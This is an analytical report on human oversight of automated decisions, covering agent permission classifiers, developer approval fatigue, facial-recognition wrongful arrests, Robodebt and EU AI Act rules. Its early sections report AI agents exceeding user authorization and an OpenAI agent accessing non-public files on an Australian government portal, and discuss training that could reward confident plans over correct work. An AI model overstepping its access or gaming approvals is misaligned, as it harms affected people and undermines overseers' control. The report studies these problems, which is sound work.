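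In auto mode, the classifier checks the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

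The March version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. This is difficult for both software and people because whether a step is acceptable depends on what the user meant several messages ago.

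The reviewer with ten agents gets 960 requests in eight hours. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, she sees roughly one dangerous request a day, and at the testers' rate she would catch one about every eight working days. A classifier that catches 89% would miss one about every nine or ten working days and block around four harmless actions a day. The rates come from different sets of commands, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows why a company would prefer the classifier for routine work.

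Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, since users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The March post calls the classifier an improvement for people who had switched off permission checks and "arguably a regression" for anyone who examines each action. Both posts still advise people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Nobody seems to know whether people would review these changes better because requests have become rare or worse because they are out of practice.

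### Rubber-stamping or watching the results

All this could mean either that people are rubber-stamping or that they have sensibly moved their attention from single steps to plans and results, where they can do more good. The best evidence on which is right comes from a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026, because it asked the same people about both kinds of checking.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of these developers watched their agent's output and intervened when necessary. Salerno and colleagues also found that people do more than click "approve": 69% of their respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents mid-task, 52% checked the result at the end, and half set limits in advance.

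Users mostly watch whether the agent is doing the job properly. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may therefore have little to do with safety.

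Developers who reviewed code closely weren't much more careful about approving actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent can read a password file or send data to an outside service without leaving a trace in the code. A log of the agent's actions would help, but only 20% of the developers kept or audited one.

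Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom used more safeguards, as would be expected if they were deliberately replacing step-by-step approval with other protections. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also laxer than others about six of the seven types of action.

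These are self-reports from volunteers, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. Still, the answers suggest that people have moved their attention to mistakes they can see in the result and fix. For those mistakes, watching the outcome is probably better than approving 120 steps an hour. But for actions that nobody can reverse, or that leave no trace in the result, approval looks much more like rubber-stamping.

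Watching outcomes also depends on someone noticing problems in time. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and notified the agency responsible on September 10. The government said that the agent had not accessed individual medical data. If it had, 54 days would have passed before anyone could begin to limit the harm.

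### When code arrives faster than people can review it

People can also struggle to keep up with reviewing finished work. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a batch of code that a colleague checks before it is added to the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a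 comment.

The share of changes that the company later had to reverse or fix stayed flat. This is the best evidence against alarm, because if human reviewers had been catching many serious errors, that share should have risen as human review declined. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the errors instead, or perhaps many of the human reviews had never caught much. But the number of changes doubled, so the total number of reversals also about doubled. Reversals also reflect only the faults that someone has noticed, which leaves out undiscovered security holes and parts of the program that nobody on the team understands any longer. The company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound and not as typical.

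Teams are also using AI to review code, not only to write it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and only 1% had no experience with AI review. The interviews suggest that developers turn to these tools because of the rising volume of code to review, but the results don't support the idea that the tools make that volume manageable. One reason may be that AI-written code takes more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent without independently checking its code.

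Under this pressure, half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that they sometimes approved code they only partly understood, because rewriting it would have taken too long. 46% feared being blamed for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer saw as their own, and seven in ten said that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what their agents produced. Although 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least half of the supervision activities on the researchers' list as very or extremely demanding. Agents apparently take over much of the writing and leave people with more of the checking, the hard part that Bainbridge predicted automation would leave to them.

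### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while also approving steps, checking results and foreseeing consequences. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can read them. Because the agent usually works, she gradually stops taking part, just watches, and loses track of what is going on. Over time she may also lose the skill to do the task herself, which psychologists call deskilling. On the rare occasions when the agent fails, she is less able to deal with it than before she started supervising.

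The short-term part of this argument has fair support, including the decline in testers' detection rate within a session. The evidence for the long-term part comes mostly from other kinds of automation, studies of people who write or learn with AI, and programmers' own accounts. The long-term claim is plausible, but a decline within a session might disappear after a night's sleep, and nobody has followed a group of agent supervisors for long enough to see whether they get worse at supervising.

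Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approval could change the agents themselves. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge them by how users behave. Suppose the credit officer is tired and approves a short, confident plan without opening the file. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favor short, confident plans. The next version will produce more of them, which will make it even easier to approve plans without thinking, and her approvals will carry even less information. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer rewards approval as a stand-in for correct work.

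Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and nobody has yet measured it in a working product. It would occur only if developers trained on approvals, a large share of those approvals were careless, and no stronger signal, such as whether the code passes its tests, corrected the error. Anthropic's test suggests how misleading approvals could be. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so a system trained on those decisions would have been taught the wrong lesson 86% of the time.

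A simpler version of the problem could arise without retraining, in permission systems that use a person's past decisions to predict what they will allow. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that adjust their rules based on what the user allows or denies, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the adjustment. In such a system, a few hours of careless approvals could lead to lasting permissions.

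Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorize an agent's actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This difference is important, but they don't address signs that people are already adapting. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people can still be critical when a request is worth their attention.

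Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that users seldom study explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong or inspire misplaced trust. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. A short, concrete display of what will change may help more than a long explanation of why, though we can't tell from the survey whether the display made developers careful.

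The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that if developers rely on human ratings to build them, tired raters will teach them the wrong things. This is a good argument against training agents on approval alone, but it is less convincing against using a classifier, which doesn't tire. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for things that need no human judgment. But someone still has to find out what the classifier misses. Anthropic could test its classifier on 52 real cases of overreach partly because employees had read the agent's requests and refused them.

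## Human review when AI watches and scores people

When the police or welfare offices use AI to watch or score people, a reviewer's careless approval harms someone else, whereas a programmer who approves a bad command mostly risks her own work. The person harmed may not know that AI was involved.

The Metropolitan Police in London use live facial recognition. Cameras scan passers-by, and software turns each face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist. If the similarity between two templates passes a set threshold, an officer in a control van receives an alert, and officers nearby may stop the person. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. Within an hour, officers had stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him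 go. Police later said the alert related to court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

In a criminal investigation, the chain of approvals can continue with a detective, a witness, a judge and a prosecutor. Each approval makes the case look stronger, but it adds independent evidence only if the person giving it could have decided differently when the match was wrong.

### How often an alert is right

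Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are wanted. Suppose also that the system detects 90% of wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce nine true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts would be right. When very few people in a crowd are wanted, even a tiny error rate among the rest can produce more false alerts than true ones.

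How much a reviewer improves on this depends on what she looks at. The rates in the second and third rows below are also invented.

| What the reviewer does | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Confirmed alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Compares the two faces, and confirms 90% of true alerts and 50% of false ones | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Checks other evidence of identity, and confirms 99% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | 8.9 | 1 | 90% |

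When face recognition software flags someone, comparing the faces adds little because the software picks even false matches for their resemblance to someone on the watchlist. The reviewer needs evidence the software didn't use, such as an identity document or proof that the person was elsewhere.

London's system makes far fewer false matches than the one in the example. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate about 300 times lower than the example's. At that rate, with the same ten wanted people, about 96% of alerts would be correct. The force made 962 arrests after deployments that year, none of them after a false alert. Of the ten people wrongly flagged, four were not stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for under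 five minutes each.

Even when a facial recognition system makes few mistakes, the number of arrests depends greatly on how many wanted people pass the camera. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the cameras scanned 470,000 people and produced one false alert, and police made 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned over 500,000 faces, also with one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology.

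These are police figures, and they don't include the wanted people whom the cameras missed. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, particularly without knowing the racial makeup of the people who walked past the cameras, but they are a good reason to keep counting such cases. Even a correct match may not justify an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, points out that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

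Live recognition at least lets officers check an alert on the spot, because the person is in front of them, but this only helps if they are willing to believe that person. In February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to an image of his brother. According to the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers asked Thompson to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

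### When the second look repeats the first

Detectives also use facial recognition to look for an unknown suspect. They upload an image, often from a security camera, and the software searches a database for the most similar faces. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Florida crab fisherman Robert Dillon, explains why these searches are prone to error. Florida's database held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search may well find a lookalike even if the culprit isn't in the database. A list of 20 candidates contains at least 19 wrong ones. A score of 93% measures only how similar two face templates are, not the probability that the candidate is the suspect.

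Police often then show a witness the candidate's photo among "fillers", photos of people they know to be innocent. They choose fillers that resemble the candidate, but the software chose the candidate because he resembles the culprit. He is therefore likely to be the closest match to the face the witness remembers, whether or not he is guilty. A witness guessing among six photos would pick an innocent candidate one time in six, and a witness who remembers the culprit well is more likely to pick him.

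The complaint counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect matches. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photos. The true number is probably higher, because the known cases tend to involve people with a strong alibi or a lawyer. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches the police ran.

Dillon's case involved a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Witnesses described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to the complaint, the officer knew that license-plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident, but left this out of his warrant application. The officer also showed the photos to a witness who had not seen the crime. These are allegations in a lawsuit,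 but the distance and the plate records are evidence a reviewer could have added, because they did not depend on Dillon's face.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run the search for Dillon, also arrested Jalil Richardson. The software had flagged him as an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody. The office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor, but Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) found only one other investigative step, a photo lineup for the witness and the witness's brother.

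As a match passes between offices, police can also stop being told that it came from facial recognition. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe how a bank investigator looking for a fraudster emailed her picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who later spent six months in jail. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives in those two counties could mistake the result of one unexplained search for a recognition backed by another police investigation.

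Sometimes a facial recognition match leads an officer to distrust evidence that contradicts it. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driver's license with his photo. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the licensing office and arrested him. The officer later testified that the match had needed corroboration and that he had none.

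Some police have treated a match with more care than others. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, had Angela Lipps arrested in Tennessee over a series of bank thefts, and she spent nearly six months in custody. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, relaying Fox News and her lawsuit, reports that police in neighboring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If this account is right, only one of the two forces reviewed the match properly. Training and departmental habits can therefore affect how well police review a match, although most departments in these cases already had a written policy against relying on a match alone. Detroit and Indiana have adopted a more specific rule, which bars arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

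A correct facial recognition match can still lead police to the wrong person. In a Florida police sting, someone copied photos of a supermarket manager from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. Facial recognition correctly identified the manager, who had nothing to do with the messages, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped him. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that a judge signed the warrant and prosecutors advanced the charges although no one had done the basic work of finding out who sent the messages.

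### When judges and caseworkers override a score

Courts and welfare agencies also use software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. Officials can usually override these scores. It is hard to establish whether overrides improve decisions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this for bail decisions by comparing judges who differed in how readily they released similar defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better because they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking details. A credit officer who has spoken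 to the applicant has the same kind of advantage.

A more favorable example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what workers did when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. They could do this because they had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score.

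In a later study of the same office, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. Following the tool automatically would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the office investigated, and the workers' decisions reduced it to nine points. The smaller gap doesn't show that each decision was right, since the office may never learn what happened to a child whose case it didn't investigate.

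An official may also override a score because she wants something the score doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how Virginia judges used risk scores in sentencing. Young defendants tended to have high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges treated them leniently, following a long tradition of regarding youth as a reason for mercy. This leniency is part of the reason the scores did not clearly reduce reoffending. The overrides were mistakes if the only goal is to prevent crime, but many of them may have been right if punishment should also reflect how much blame a person deserves.

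### How Robodebt removed the checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency keeps generating alerts but stops investigating them. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. A mismatch was a reasonable ground for asking questions because it could mean someone had hidden earnings.

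Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches themselves and could obtain payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, the agency left welfare recipients to explain the mismatches, often with payslips several years old. If a recipient didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system spread her annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. A caseworker with her payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes, but the scheme saved money by not having caseworkers collect payslips.

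Other people who could have stopped the scheme did notice the fault. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before it began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against the method. The government did not challenge the ruling but went on using averages for everyone else, so the review worked for one person without correcting the scheme. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

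### Reviewing the work of general-purpose AI

In all these cases, a reviewer could in principle have checked the output against something else. In the policing preprint *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that such a check is impossible for many tasks police now give to general-purpose AI, such as large language models.

Relins and Birks start with narrow AI, which is built for a single task such as face matching. It outputs a score or a category, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to check the calculation, only decide whether the output makes sense given what she knows about the wider situation. A language model that summarizes a case file, by contrast, does the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have done. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in it, she must either already know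 the right analysis, which makes the model's work redundant, or work it out herself, which means doing the work again. They conclude that a police force cannot have both the time savings and meaningful review, and that calling for both is "incoherent".

The argument is convincing for some tasks, but checking an answer can take much less time than finding it. Suppose a detective has 3,000 messages from a suspect's phone. Reading them at ten seconds each would take over eight hours. A model summarizes them in 12 claims and cites the message behind each one. If she spends two minutes per claim reading the cited message and those around it, she can check all 12 in 24 minutes.

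This shows her whether the 12 claims are true, but not whether the summary is complete. If the model left out the one message that clears the suspect, checking the references won't reveal it. Reading 300 randomly chosen messages would take 50 minutes and give her a one in ten chance of finding it. To be sure, she would have to read everything, as Relins and Birks predict. She could therefore sensibly use the model to look for an alibi, since any alibi it finds is easy to confirm, but it would be dangerous to conclude from its summary that there isn't one.

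Relins and Birks cite a test in which AI-written computer code often passed automatic checks but was still unfit for use, so a quick check may not cover everything that matters. They also note that the stakes can change after someone has written a summary. A supervisor may later read a routine incident report when deciding whether a child is in danger.

Their argument is weaker when the reviewer already knows the facts and only wants help with the writing. An officer who took part in an incident can check a draft report against her own memory and still save herself the typing. But she may not check it, and the model may have very little information to work from. The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* describes an American immigration agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to write the narrative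 of a use-of-force report. The judge found discrepancies between official accounts and body-camera footage, and wrote that the use of ChatGPT might explain the inaccuracies. The judge could find them only because the cameras had recorded events independently of both the agent and the model.

The wrongful arrests also suggest that the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI matters less than Relins and Birks think. Facial recognition is narrow AI, and the detectives knew, or could easily have found out, that their suspect lived hundreds of miles away. That kind of outside knowledge should make review work, but they still didn't review the match properly. Relins and Birks are right that general-purpose AI can leave reviewers unable to check its output, but reviewers who can check also need a reason to do so.

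They recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to test it on specific police tasks, and that forces choose narrow tools where those are adequate. A pause seems reasonable for summaries that influence whether someone is charged, because omissions in them are hard to find and very harmful. It is harder to justify for a task such as finding a quotation, because an officer can check the result in seconds.

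### Effects on people under surveillance

Surveillance can change what people do even if no one ever stops them. The best-established effect is on crime. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with ordinary cameras compared with areas without them, with the clearest effect in car parks. In the Croydon facial recognition pilot, crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but without a comparison area we can't tell how much of that came from the technology. Some of the fall may also have come from arresting wanted people rather than from deterrence.

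More worryingly, people who are watched may avoid lawful activities, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after June 2013, when the press revealed the extent of American online surveillance. What people did is better evidence than what they say they would do, but other changes in the news could have contributed to the drop, and reading at home is different from walking past a camera.

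Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) mentions a UN study which found that digital surveillance has a chilling effect whether it is real or only perceived. If so, a low false-match rate would not remove the effect, since people may stay away because of what they believe the cameras can do. In May 2026, London police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, on the approaches to an anti-immigration march. Nobody has measured whether the cameras kept anyone at home. They can't record people who stayed away, so any estimate would need a comparison with similar marches or a survey of people who considered going.

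Someone whom a system wrongly flags can try to contest the decision, but Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight usually concentrates on the judge or caseworker who uses the system. Ji asks whether the person being judged has room to understand and question the judgment. She can't do that unless she knows a system was used. Yu and Wessler say that the Maryland police concealed their use of facial recognition from the court that issued Williams's warrant. The detective who obtained a warrant for Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky wrote that he had found his photo "using investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*.

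Osorio eventually proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when someone tried to cash a forged check in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025, four months after his arrest, and he had spent about two weeks in custody. He sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The case is at an early stage, and the judge was considering the facts as Osorio alleges them.

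Other legal challenges have failed. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her after a false match. A judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer in 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). In London, Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch argued that the police policy gave officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use live facial recognition. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2026 but did not decide whether scanning so many people was proportionate, because the two had not raised that question.

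Winning may not undo the harm either. The Florida supermarket manager spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. Prosecutors dropped the charges and a judge ordered the case expunged, but the court clerk took more than a year to remove it from the public database, and did so only when The Florida Trib began asking questions.

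## What the law asks of a human overseer and who gets the blame

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to prevent harms such as wrongful arrests, whereas court cases come after them. It sets conditions for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in lending, hiring and policing. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the bank.

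None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, under the amended Article 113 reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. According to the National Law Review, these uses include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028. A private company's system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old system for years.

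### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the rule as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. A human reviewer is therefore supposed to be an additional safeguard, and having one doesn't excuse a system that fails those requirements.

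The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in, as with an override button, or specify them for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that officers open the bank statements before confirming a refusal. The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do the following:

| Clause of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | In the loan example |
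|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that it handles parental leave badly |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Notice that she has stopped opening the statements |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 71 is a probability or only a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve the loan despite the score |
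| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Stop the refusal letters without losing the applications |

In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, clauses (a) and (c) concern epistemic access, and (d) and (e) causal power. But Article 14 requires the provider to enable this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A system with clear instructions and a working override could comply even if the officer confirmed every wrong refusal.

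Clause (b) is probably the weakest, because knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators can enforce a duty of awareness. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie in the workplace. A software company that puts a warning on the screen still can't reduce the number of files the bank expects the officer to close.

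Article 14 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second person who only compares faces adds little. In the earlier example of a crowd, 14% of confirmed alerts were right after one reviewer had compared the faces. If a second reviewer did equally well and made mistakes independently of the first, about seven true alerts and 25 false ones would remain, so 23% of the confirmed alerts would be right. This gain would mostly disappear if the same resemblance misled both reviewers, so one of them should check other evidence of identity.

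The two-person rule also has a large exception. National or EU law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider two-person verification disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty, yet the rule may give a suspect less protection from the police than it gives a shopper from a store's cameras.

### What the bank has to do

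The provider can't choose the bank's staff. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", so a bank could no longer treat whoever happens to click "confirm" as its safeguard. This fits Gaube and colleagues' view that organisations have to assign oversight deliberately.

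"Support" could be the most useful word in the provision, because it might include enough time to read a file. But Article 26 doesn't define it and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether a trained officer with full authority but only five minutes per file has enough support.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend it and report the problem. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

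Article 26 has separate rules for police who run face searches on recorded images. They generally have to request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They don't need it to first identify a suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, which is the stage at which the searches in the Florida cases went wrong. Police may not make a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on the output" of such a search. If this rule had applied in Florida, the police could have argued that they also had a photo lineup, even though the software had chosen the suspect's face in it.

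### Why "solely" matters

The same word limits Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them similarly seriously, as a loan refusal does. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations preparing for the AI Act take cues from the GDPR.

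Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

A bank can try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer confirm each automated decision. It can then argue that the decision isn't solely automated, so the applicant has no right under the article to have a human reconsider it. In guidance adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Even so, Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, and they gain nothing further under it by making her more effective than the minimum.

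The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA about her creditworthiness. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

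SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If the court had accepted this argument, nobody would have owed the applicant much of an explanation. The court instead held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

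The judgment focuses less on whether a person was present and more on how much she relied on the machine. But it sets no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score, and a lender's confirmation rate can't show whether reliance was strong, since officers who rarely override a score may be copying it or may simply agree with a good system. The case also involved two separate organisations, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a bank calculates the score and its own officer confirms it.

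In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

### California's test of human involvement

Under regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, must tell people in advance, explain its use on request and often let them opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

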